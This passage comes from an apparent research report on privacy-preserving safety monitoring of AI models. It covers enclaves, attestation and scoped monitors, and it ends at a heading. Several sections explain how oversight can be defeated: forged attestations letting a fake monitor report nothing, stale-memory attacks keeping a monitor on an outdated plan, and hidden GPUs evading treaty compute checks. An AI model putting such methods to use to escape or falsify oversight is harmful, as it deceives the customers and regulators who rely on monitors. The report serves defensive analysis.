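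The permanent law, which critics call Chat Control, is still under negotiation. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. The European Parliament wants searches to target specific users and cover only known material. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that it also insists on a judge's permission.

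In late November the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out. Then Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side of the talks, proposed deleting the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that the German Bar Association believed this could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists had just published another open letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considers this far from certain.

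### United Kingdom law in December 2026

On 16 November, the British regulator Ofcom said it had no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate devices. Under its new rules, large platforms must look for known and new abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly, Martin reports. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. In encrypted apps, a platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that the police have identified.

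Client-side scanning could still arrive through section 121 of the same act, which lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find child abuse material, even in private messages. The software must first meet the government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA [child sexual exploitation and abuse] content* (2026), published on 4 September. The standards also cover terrorism, as the scientists' letter had predicted, but the act limits orders about terrorism to public content. Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool.

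The government wants a separate law to make it impossible for under-18s to take, view or send nude images. Nudity detection would be on by default and cover the camera and other companies' apps, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). Adults would have to prove their age to get past it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Apple and Google had moved, but "not far enough or fast enough". When the government first announced the idea in June, the encrypted messaging service Signal called it "mass surveillance", according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026).

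The government's announcement describes blocking images and doesn't mention reporting them to anyone. That would make the scanner much less intrusive than Apple's, if nothing leaves the phone. But it would examine the pictures of every adult who hadn't verified their age, and a later update could add reporting.

Officials supported the plan with figures from the IWF. The charity's service for young people received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, and 91% of the reports of online abuse it recorded in 2024 involved images that children had made themselves. Perceptual hashing would probably not be enough to detect such images, because it checks pictures against a list of known ones, and a picture a child has just taken is not on any list.

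### AI assistants in encrypted chats

Encrypted messaging apps have also begun to add AI assistants that read messages, with less public argument. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues point out that WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung have added assistants that can summarise messages or draft replies, and that these need the plaintext. An assistant is not a safety monitor, but if it runs on a company's server, messages leave the encrypted chat and the company's monitors could read them. A user who asks for a summary of a family group chat sends the company their relatives' messages as well as their own.

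de Alfaro and colleagues recommend that companies leave these assistants off until users give specific consent, and process messages on the user's own device whenever possible. They also oppose training shared models on encrypted messages, because a model may later reveal what it learned. Techniques that limit such leaks do not satisfy them, since these reduce the leakage without eliminating it. In the United States, they add, a company that advertised end-to-end encryption and then trained a public model on users' messages could face action for deceiving consumers.

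When de Alfaro and colleagues wrote, phones could run only small models, so an assistant had to send harder requests to a server. Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute on data it can't read, but it was far too slow for large models. Trusted execution environments were already practical, and de Alfaro and colleagues call them a significant improvement over ordinary servers. But they do not accept these environments as a replacement for end-to-end encryption, because the user has to trust the chip's maker and researchers keep finding new flaws in the hardware.

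## Monitors inside secure hardware

A monitor could run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a protected area of a processor. There it could compare weeks of the bank's requests without letting the AI provider's staff open them. The bank could also check which program was reading its text, which it can't do when the provider's ordinary software reads a log, even one in the bank's own cloud account.

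### How an enclave shows what it is running

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read whatever other programs hold in memory, and so can anyone who controls it. An enclave shuts them out and gives the user evidence of what is inside:

1. The processor sets aside memory for the enclave and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip. The operating system can still move the encrypted data around, but can't read it.
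2. As each piece of software loads, the processor hashes it and adds the result to a running record called the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with a public key that the enclave has just created. This signed statement is the attestation. The signing key traces back to a secret that the chip maker built into the chip.
4. The user's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the measurement with the published value for the code it expects.
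5. If both checks succeed, the user's software sets up an encryption key with the enclave and sends the prompt. If either fails, it sends nothing.

Each addition to the measurement includes everything that came before:

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ H(next piece of software))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Changing one line of the first program to load changes the final measurement, and no program that loads later can restore the original value. The user's software sends a random number for the processor to sign, which stops the operator from reusing an attestation made before the code changed.

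Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes two ways to use them with secure enclaves. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100 and later chips, can have their own enclave and exchange only encrypted data with the main processor. Engineers can also attach an ordinary GPU to the main processor's enclave, but the text then travels between the chips unencrypted.

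### Whom the customer must still trust

Relying on a monitor inside secure hardware means trusting the chip maker first. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone with access to the maker's signing keys could produce a valid attestation for any code, without owning the chip. Customers also have to assume that the chip isolates memory as advertised, although they can inspect little of its design or manufacture.

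Customers must also trust whoever wrote the code, because a program that copies every prompt to a stranger can still have a genuine attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to audit the source code, and that the program use the customer's text only as needed for the model to produce its answer. A misuse monitor also uses the text for another purpose, so an auditor would have to examine that use separately.

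Someone also has to check the code. Even if the published source is harmless, the program on the server may contain something extra. The surest protection is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get exactly the same program, and so the same measurement. Most banks would leave this work to outside specialists, whom they would then also have to trust.

The measurement must also cover the program's settings. If it leaves out a setting called "save prompts", the operator can turn that setting on without changing the attestation. Gloria Z considers gaps like this perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised them in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

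All this assumes that software performs the checks. Tinfoil, a company that runs open-weight AI models in enclaves, supplies software that verifies the attestation on every connection. Its *Security and Privacy FAQ* warns that customers who connect without this software skip that check and can only examine the evidence afterwards.

### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, three parties distrust one another. The model's owner wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret, the user wants to keep the text secret, and the cloud company wants to show that it can read neither. The weights are stored encrypted, and a separate key service gives the enclave the key only after checking its attestation.

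The user's text sometimes has the same protection. In one arrangement, the user's software encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. In another, the cloud company decrypts the prompt and passes it to the enclave. This second arrangement protects the model's weights from the cloud company, but not the user's text. Both can be called "confidential computing", so a customer can't tell from the term alone whose data is protected, or from whom.

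The paper divides the risks into two groups. Some come with the components that everyone has to buy: flaws in the chips, tampering at a supplier, or a breakthrough against the encryption. The company running the service can do little about these except watch for news and install patches quickly. The other risks come from the company's own mistakes. It might leave on a debugging mode that lets the operator look inside the enclave, let too many people edit the rules for releasing keys, or forget to withdraw the keys from an old version with a known flaw. A customer could detect some of these mistakes from the attestation, but not a badly written key policy on another server.

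### Services from Apple, Meta and Google

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The main rule in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is that the servers may use personal data only to fulfil the user's request, may not keep it afterwards, even in logs, and may never make it available to Apple's staff. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reported that the same principles apply there, including "non-targetability", which means that an attacker should not be able to single out one user's requests. InfoQ (2026) reported that the rollout began as a preview, that the certificate company DigiCert checks the attestations independently of Google, and that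 Apple continues to run its own servers as well.

Meta uses enclaves for Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages, and for Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its AI assistant. Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Gloria Z found that the designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil share a pattern. The user's software verifies an attestation and opens an encrypted channel to the enclave, and the company tries to prove that it cannot see the text.

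That promise limits what a safety monitor can do. Under Apple's rule, a classifier inside the enclave could refuse a harmful request, since refusing is a way of answering it. But it could not flag the user's account, which would be a separate use of the data, or keep the text to compare with later requests, which would break the rule against retention. Apple's system would therefore miss the bank's intruder, whose four requests look harmless one at a time.

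Meta and Google can likewise run a classifier in the enclave that blocks a reply. But their staff can't open a flagged conversation and read the surrounding messages, as OpenAI's reviewers do. Either company could add code that sends a flag or a copy of the text out of the enclave. This would change the software's measurement, so outsiders who inspect the software would have a chance to notice.

Giving up human review is less risky for an assistant that mostly summarises family messages than for a model that can help break into a payment system. Customers of the most capable models don't yet have this choice. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered confidential GPU computing through its model API as of September 2026. Google and Amazon both rent out enclaves, but their AI model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock,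 did not run models in them. The survey estimates that vendors could offer this within two or three years if a regulator required it.

A monitor can also send its flags only to the person it is meant to protect. Meta (2026) describes a WhatsApp feature, Scam Alert, that looks for signs of fraud in a conversation and warns the user, without showing the warning to the other person or automatically reporting anything to Meta. The user decides whether to block the sender. A user who marks the chat as trusted can choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages received, to help correct mistakes. This works for fraud because the person warned is the likely victim, whereas someone planning an attack would ignore the warning.

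### How much enclaves slow a model down

Several groups measured in 2026 how the protection affects performance on NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports similar comparisons made for Tinfoil, mainly of the delay between tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Yin and Wang (2026) tested two other Blackwell systems.

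| Measurement | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 30–40% less output |
| Verma and Drean, adapted software | about 1% more delay per token |
| Verma and Drean, unadapted software | from 30% to over 100% more delay per token |
| Yin and Wang | 13–27% less output |

The figures differ so much because the slowdown comes from moving instructions and data across encrypted connections, while the GPU calculates at nearly full speed in every case. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took 15.7 millionths of a second with the protection on and 3.45 with it off. In a test that needed about 181 instructions for each token, the protected system took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one command, the difference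 fell to 4%.

NVIDIA advertises speeds of "up to 98%" of normal, which is consistent with the best results but applies to a well-prepared system. A provider that needs 100 GPUs without enclaves would need about 103 if it lost 3% of its output, and 137 if it lost 27%. That difference could determine whether a provider offers enclaves to everyone or only to banks that pay extra.

Delay matters less for a monitor that scans stored logs overnight than for a chatbot, because nobody is waiting for the monitor's output. Training in an enclave adds more overhead, 10–13% in the tests by Asad and Grunseid and 18–32% in those by Verma and Drean. A company that wanted to train its classifier on real conversations without letting staff read them would have to accept that overhead, and the finished classifier could still reveal some of what it had learned from them.

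These are all measurements of speed. Asad and Grunseid explicitly leave open whether the protection holds against an attacker.

### A monitor that releases a single flag

In September 2026, Tinfoil explained how it monitors its chat service. It evaluates AI models before offering them, and other models inside enclaves then check the replies users receive against part of its acceptable use policy. If a reply breaks the rules, a flag and the conversation's identifier may leave the enclave, and Tinfoil links them to the user's account. The conversation and the category of the violation stay inside. According to Tinfoil's *Privacy Policy*, the flag is a single bit of information, and repeated violations can lead to suspension or a ban.

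Tinfoil therefore learns less from a flag than OpenAI does under Private Safety Processing, which reports a category and a severity. Tinfoil still sees other data, including the user's IP address and the time and token count of each request. If the user turns on web search, the text of each search also goes to an outside search company.

How much a one-bit flag reveals depends on the monitor's rules. A flag from a monitor that looked only for requests about methods of suicide would come close to disclosing a diagnosis. Tinfoil learns much less from a flag when the monitor covers weapons, fraud and a dozen other subjects, provided that the category stays inside the secure hardware.

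Withholding the text also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the monitor wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 1,000, a user who had 1,000 conversations a year would get one false flag a year on average. If three flags in a year led to a ban and the errors were independent, about 8% of such users would be banned each year without having broken a rule. Real errors would fall repeatedly on the same users, because a toxicologist who sets off the monitor once will probably do so again. Tinfoil could not tell the toxicologist from a poisoner unless the user shared the conversations.

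The arrangement suits Tinfoil partly because it serves open-weight models, so anyone it bans can run the same model elsewhere. Tinfoil also doesn't monitor text that customers' own software sends through its API. If the hypothetical bank connected that way, no monitor would read the loan officer's note about a client's divorce or look for the intruder.

### Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring

Tinfoil decides what its monitor looks for, although customers can inspect the code. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, instead proposes that the AI provider and the customer both sign a plan setting out the monitor's scope. An open-source language model, running in an enclave with an attestation, carries out the plan as the classifier. It never evaluates a question outside the agreed scope, and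 both sides must sign again to change that scope.

The paper presents this mainly as a way to combine safety monitoring with zero data retention (ZDR). Comparing requests from different days would still require a stored log, but the log could be encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it. This would protect the bank from curious staff and from anyone who steals the disk.

For the bank, a plan might look like this:

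| Part of the plan | Agreed content |
|---|---|
| What the monitor may look for | Stolen accounts, preparations to attack payment systems, development of malware |
| What it may read | All requests from the bank's accounts in the past 30 days, with the account and time |
| What the bank receives | Category, severity and the identifiers of the requests |
| What the provider receives | One of eight categories and one of four severity levels |

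The bank's software would check the attestation and confirm that the enclave was using the signed plan before sending it the requests. Each night, the classifier would read the whole month's requests together and would have a reasonable chance of connecting the intruder's four. The bank's security team would get the four identifiers and look up the requests in its own records. The provider would learn that the bank had a serious intrusion alert.

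The classifier would also read the loan officer's note, but the plan limits each alert to one of eight categories and one of four severities, so the classifier could not pass on the note's contents. This allows 32 possible alerts, or five bits of information (2⁵ = 32), which is less than it takes to spell two letters of the client's name. If the plan instead allowed a short written explanation, the classifier might mention the divorce. Fixed fields are therefore better for privacy, although they give the provider less information for deciding whether to restrict the account.

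If the provider later added a question about the bank's plans to switch to a competitor, the enclave would not run it. This is the main advantage over Anthropic's help pages and OpenAI's settings, which the companies can change without the customer's agreement.

### What a signature does not settle

The signature fixes the wording of the scope, but that wording may be vague. Under a plan to look for "insider threats", a monitor could flag a thief or an employee who asks how to report a manager for fraud, and the attestation would be valid in either case.

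The bank may also have little choice about signing. If it needs the model and every provider offers the same broad plan, it will know what the monitor does but have little power to object. A large bank could negotiate, as several did with Anthropic over customer-held logs, but a clinic with ten employees would probably accept the standard terms, as it does for its other software.

Requiring both signatures also delays changes the customer should want. If criminals start using a new technique on Friday, the provider may need to update the monitor that evening, before the bank's lawyers have reviewed the change. The two sides could agree in advance to allow emergency changes that expire after a few days, but each exception gives the provider back some of the power that requiring both signatures took away.

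To catch an intruder who attacks several banks, the banks would all have to let one enclave read everything. They might accept that more readily than sending the text to each other, but their lawyers would have to consider the customers of every bank involved.

The choice of classifier involves another compromise, because both sides can examine an open model but it may be less capable than the provider's own. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which proposes using an AI model in an enclave to answer true-or-false questions about private records, describes a similar trade-off. Its system can either keep everything in the enclave with a small open-weight model or send requests to a more capable model outside. The paper calls the second option "a large compromise" but says it is often necessary for difficult judgements. For the bank, that option would mean sending the text outside the enclave meant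 to contain it.

The provider could instead put its secret classifier in the enclave and publish only a hash of it. The bank could then confirm that the same classifier ran every night, but would have to trust the provider about what the classifier looked for.

The largest gap is that the provider's ordinary servers could copy the plaintext to a second monitor that no one had signed for, unless the provider's main model also runs in an enclave. With Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, the bank could still see what the agreed monitor did, but it could not rule out another one.

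### Do safety and privacy conflict?

Gloria Z calls the choice between verification and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy", arguing that an enclave can require every request to pass through a safety classifier and still keep the text from the company. Flagged conversations could go to a second enclave, where another program makes the moderation decision. An outside auditor could request attestations to confirm that these steps were in place, without reading anyone's messages. Sai Deep Tetali, head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, similarly argued in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without people routinely reading users' data.

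A company can stop some misuse without being able to read everything. Tinfoil already runs a monitor in an enclave, and the slowdown from using an enclave can be small. An auditor who wants to know whether every prompt passed through a particular classifier may learn more from an attestation than from reading a thousand prompts.

An attestation shows which code is running, but somebody still has to judge whether the classifier catches attackers, uses narrow categories and keeps private information out of its alerts. Developers can test the classifier on invented conversations, but those may not resemble what a bank's staff write. Someone usually has to read some of the real flags to find out how often the classifier is wrong about real people. The bank's own staff could do this and report only the error rate.

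A second program that reviews the first one's flags would help catch obvious mistakes, but it could not contact the bank for context. Tetali listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems still to solve. Updates are difficult because every change to a classifier changes its measurement, so customers have to decide whether to trust the new version. Having an auditor approve each version could cause delays, and biologists would not have wanted to wait months for Anthropic's less restrictive biology classifier.

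### From chat services to treaties

Some researchers want to use the same hardware to enforce limits on AI development. If governments agreed to ban certain models or large training runs, each would want evidence that the others were complying, but none would want foreign inspectors reading its companies' data or copying their models. Inspectors could instead check attestations from a data centre's machines showing that they ran only approved software. Gloria Z thinks such checks could grow out of commercial products, since companies already have a financial reason to build services that customers can verify are private.

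An attestation covers one enclave, however, and the operator of the machine can start another that runs something different. An inspector might receive flawless attestations for everything the operator chose to declare. Gloria Z gives an example with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, whose operator hides 1% of the capacity:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ calculations per second = 10¹⁷ calculations per second

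At that rate, the hidden GPUs would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Inspectors would therefore need other evidence, such as the building's electricity use, its network traffic, and random checks in which they repeat a declared computation to see whether the result matches.

The commercial case is easier because a cloud company that cheats its customers risks its business and normally has no control over the chip maker. A government hiding a training run could have unsupervised access to the machines for months and some influence over the factory that made them. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is the difficulty of auditing the hardware, and doubts that countries would accept a system that relied entirely on chip makers based in one of them.

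## Known attacks on secure hardware and the replies to them

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. Each required someone to attach a device to the server's memory, and none of the devices cost more than $1,000. A fourth attack, published in September 2026, used a $159 device. A bank that relies on an attestation from a chip in somebody else's building needs to know what the building's owner could do to that chip.

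### Four attacks on a server's memory

A processor keeps most of an enclave's encrypted data in separate memory modules, so the data has to leave the chip. The attackers watched or interfered with this traffic on servers whose operating systems they already controlled.

Intel makes two kinds of enclave. SGX protects part of a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a server with others). AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

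| Attack | Memory | Enclaves affected | Cost of device | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | about $50 | Exposed and corrupted protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | under $1,000 | Stole an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | Stole Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |
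| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 | Made processors use out-of-date data, and forged attestations on TDX |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and colleagues in Britain developed Battering RAM. SecurityWeek reported that the same researchers had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 of equipment, and that the new attack got past the defences Intel and AMD had since added. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which took the key from a machine "in fully trusted status", according to The Hacker News (2025). A customer who checked that machine's attestation would have found nothing wrong. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that taking the key took less than 45 minutes.

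Members of the WireTap team then extended their work to DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They note that earlier research put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand electronics for under $1,000 and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same. According to Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack affects its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors.

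TEE.fail exploits deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text. Someone watching the memory can't read the text, but can see when it repeats. If a monitor stored "no alert" in the same place every night from Monday to Saturday and something else on Sunday, the watcher could tell that Sunday was different. Chuang and colleagues used such patterns to work out secret keys. Intel's older chips for personal computers had stronger encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection so that its server chips could encrypt up to a terabyte.

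*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, which works because the encryption doesn't show how old the data is. If an attacker stops new data from reaching memory, the old data stays there and still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't tell that it is out of date. In principle, a monitor could keep following an old plan after the provider and the customer had agreed on a narrower one.

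On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this gap to read another virtual machine's memory and then put everything back, so the victim's attestation still looked normal. An optional, stronger mode of TDX blocks that attack, but it doesn't stop attackers from giving their own malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. The device is also harder to notice than earlier DDR5 devices, which slowed the server's memory down. It runs at full speed, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

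### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked secret

A thief who reads one enclave's memory and finds the loan officer's note about a client's divorce harms that client, and perhaps other people whose text was in the same enclave. A stolen attestation key can do much more damage, because customers use its signature to decide which machines to trust with their text.

With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign attestations for any computer, including one with no enclave. If a dishonest provider used such a key, the bank's software would receive a valid signature on the measurement of the agreed monitor. The software would then send a month of requests to an ordinary server, where the provider could read them. The false monitor could also report no findings, whatever the requests contained. "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output," the researchers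 wrote, as quoted by The Hacker News.

To read memory directly, an operator needs a device in each target server, but a stolen key works for all of them until the chip maker revokes it, so cheating more customers doesn't take more resources.

The forged attestations also defeated NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads. A GPU produces its own attestation, but the customer relies on the main processor's enclave to show that the GPU is part of the same protected machine. Because Chuang and colleagues could fake the enclave's evidence, they could present an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, then run workloads unprotected while still passing NVIDIA's checks. One of the two applications they broke this way was a front end for a language model, the kind of service that would handle the bank's prompts.

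The results on AMD were less severe. The researchers extracted signing keys that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestations. Someone with the stolen keys could impersonate that program but couldn't forge attestations for any computer they chose.

TEE.fail also showed the danger of sharing one key among many enclaves. Secret Network, a blockchain service, gives all the computers that run it the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one computer's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which could decrypt data across the whole network. A provider that let every monitoring enclave decrypt every customer's log would take the same risk. Separate keys for each customer would limit the loss to customers whose data the compromised computer handled.

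The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because a customer cannot tell a well-forged attestation from a genuine one.

### Attacks that need only software

Whoever runs a server can also attack some enclaves without opening the case. Two attacks on AMD processors became public in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Mior, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, let the attacker read and change protected memory and forge attestations, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker needed control of the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and of the software that starts the server. Skyfall, by ETH Zurich and Google, required control of only the hypervisor and recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD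 listed its first fixes for both in August and planned to give server makers the rest in November and December. Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse in 2025 and Fabricked, also interfered with AMD's SEV-SNP during startup. On Intel's TDX, an attack called TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts to language models with over 90% similarity while the memory stayed encrypted, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding the traces such attacks use. Intel, in *TDXRay* (2026), advises developers to prevent this by following its guidance on writing software, while AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, calls the techniques already known and out of scope. Intel also disclosed critical flaws in TDX software in November, according to Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026).

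Outsiders can often check whether a machine has the fix for a software flaw, because an attestation can include the version of the processor's own software. When Google's researchers found a serious flaw in AMD's enclaves, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed the minimum versions customers should look for in their attestation reports. The bank's software could refuse to send anything to a machine running an older version. Without that rule, a dishonest provider could leave the flaw in place.

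Reviewers seem likely to keep finding flaws in secure hardware. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month review of a version of TDX by Google and Intel in 2025. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed, according to CRN's *Intel*. In August 2026 Google announced that it had installed fixes for several more vulnerabilities, some of which could have let the operator bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Such reviews are good for security, but each new discovery also means that the hardware was less secure than earlier attestations indicated.

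### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD repair many software flaws, but they say attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat model, the list of attackers a product is supposed to withstand. AMD gave this as its reason for not planning any mitigations in its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

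The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same point, noting that cloud companies own the servers and sell the technology as protection for data even from themselves. The researchers list three groups who might get the few minutes of access they need: insiders such as technicians and contractors, anyone who handles the equipment before it is installed, and officials who can compel access.

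Chuang and colleagues put more of the blame on how people use the chips. Intel and AMD designed them for data centres with guards and locked doors, but some blockchain services let anyone contribute a server from anywhere if it can produce a valid attestation. These services had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and laboratory conditions, and TEE.fail refuted most of that argument.

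The chip makers' position is reasonable for many ordinary customers. A shop that rents a server mostly needs protection from hackers and from the other businesses on the same machine, and enclaves help with both. The cloud company has little use for the shop's payroll records and would lose a lot if an employee were caught stealing them, so its guards and cameras help protect the shop.

A monitor in an enclave may have to be secure against the data centre's owner. The bank wants an attestation so that it doesn't have to rely on the AI provider's word about what the monitor reads. If the provider also owns the data centre, it decides who can enter the server room, which repairs need a second person present and how long camera footage is kept. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford a $159 device. The deterrent is the risk that an employee will talk, which also deters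 the company from misusing an ordinary log.

A fraudulent customer that hosts the provider's monitor in its own building could also deceive the provider by forging attestations from a monitor that never raises a flag.

Random inspections would provide limited protection. Suppose an operator has put attack devices in 10 of its 2,000 servers, and an inspector opens 100 servers at random. Each device has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. But an operator who has already stolen an attestation key can remove the devices before the inspector arrives, leaving none to find.

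### Which defences an outsider can check

Most of the available defences control who can reach the hardware, or limit what an attacker gains by reaching it.

| Defence | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised data centre | Which company vouches for the machine's location | The guards, staff and repairs |
| Hardware inventory | That a server has a certificate from the inventory | That the inspections were thorough |
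| Hidden routing | How the user's own software sends requests | That the companies involved don't combine their records |
| Key revocation | Whether a particular key is on the public list | That somebody noticed the theft |
| New memory encryption | The processor's type, if its attestation is genuine | That the new design works |

After TEE.fail, according to Chuang and colleagues, services began to check that a machine was in a secure cloud data centre before trusting its attestation. A stricter version, which several blockchain services are also introducing, accepts only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a safe place. Both checks are good defences against a stranger with a server at home, but they are much weaker against the company that runs the data centre.

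A customer could get more protection by having one company write the monitor and another own the data centre. An attack would then require the two to collude, or one to deceive the other. Apple has moved partly in this direction by running some of its private AI service in Google's data centres, though it may have done so because it needed more computers.

A secure machine protects a customer's data only if the data reaches it. In July 2026, research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine without the customer noticing. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected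 systems. The underlying problem is that an attestation describes a machine's software but not its location. An internet standards group is adding formal verification (mathematical proofs about how a protocol behaves) to its work on the subject.

Apple keeps an inventory of its Private Cloud Compute servers. When it introduced the service in 2024, Apple said it photographed each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, then inspected the server again when it reached the data centre. A third-party observer monitored the process. Each server that passed received a certificate, and iPhones refuse to send data to a server without one. This is a strong defence against servers tampered with during delivery and forged attestations from unlisted machines. Users must still trust that the inspections were careful, because their phones can check only the certificate.

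Apple also hides which user a request comes from. A relay run by another company removes the user's internet address, so an attacker who controls a few servers can't steer a chosen person's requests to them. Requests could still reach a compromised server by chance. If 5 of 1,000 servers were compromised and each request went to a random server, any single request would have a 0.5% chance of exposure, and someone who made 200 requests would have about a 63% chance of having at least one exposed (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

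This works well for an assistant that doesn't keep requests after answering them. But a monitor that compares a month of requests has to link those from the same customer, so an attacker who compromises the right machine could get the whole month's requests at once.

Revocation limits the damage after a key is stolen. The chip maker adds the key's certificate to a public list, and customers' software stops accepting signatures made with that key. But somebody has to report the theft first. Unlike a researcher, a provider that stole a key from its own server to deceive its customers will not report it.

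Better memory encryption would deal with the cause, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption in existing processors with an update. They therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Programs can disguise their own patterns in the meantime, but The Hacker News warns that this is likely to be expensive. New server chips would need encryption that varies even when the data repeats and a way to detect old data, both working across a terabyte of memory without slowing it too much. AMD sells protection against physical attacks in other products. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips in November 2026, but these are for devices outside data centres, not for the servers that would run a bank's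 monitor.

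## Inspecting data while it stays encrypted

A monitor in an enclave works on decrypted text, so anyone who defeats the hardware can read that text. Cryptographers have developed methods that let one party check another's data without receiving it in readable form. These methods rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker, but each works only for certain kinds of question.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
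|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Two secret lists | The items on both lists |
| Encrypted traffic inspection | Encrypted messages and a secret list of phrases | The places where a listed phrase occurs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted text and a classifier | An encrypted score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret data and a rule | Evidence that the data obeys the rule |

### Private set intersection

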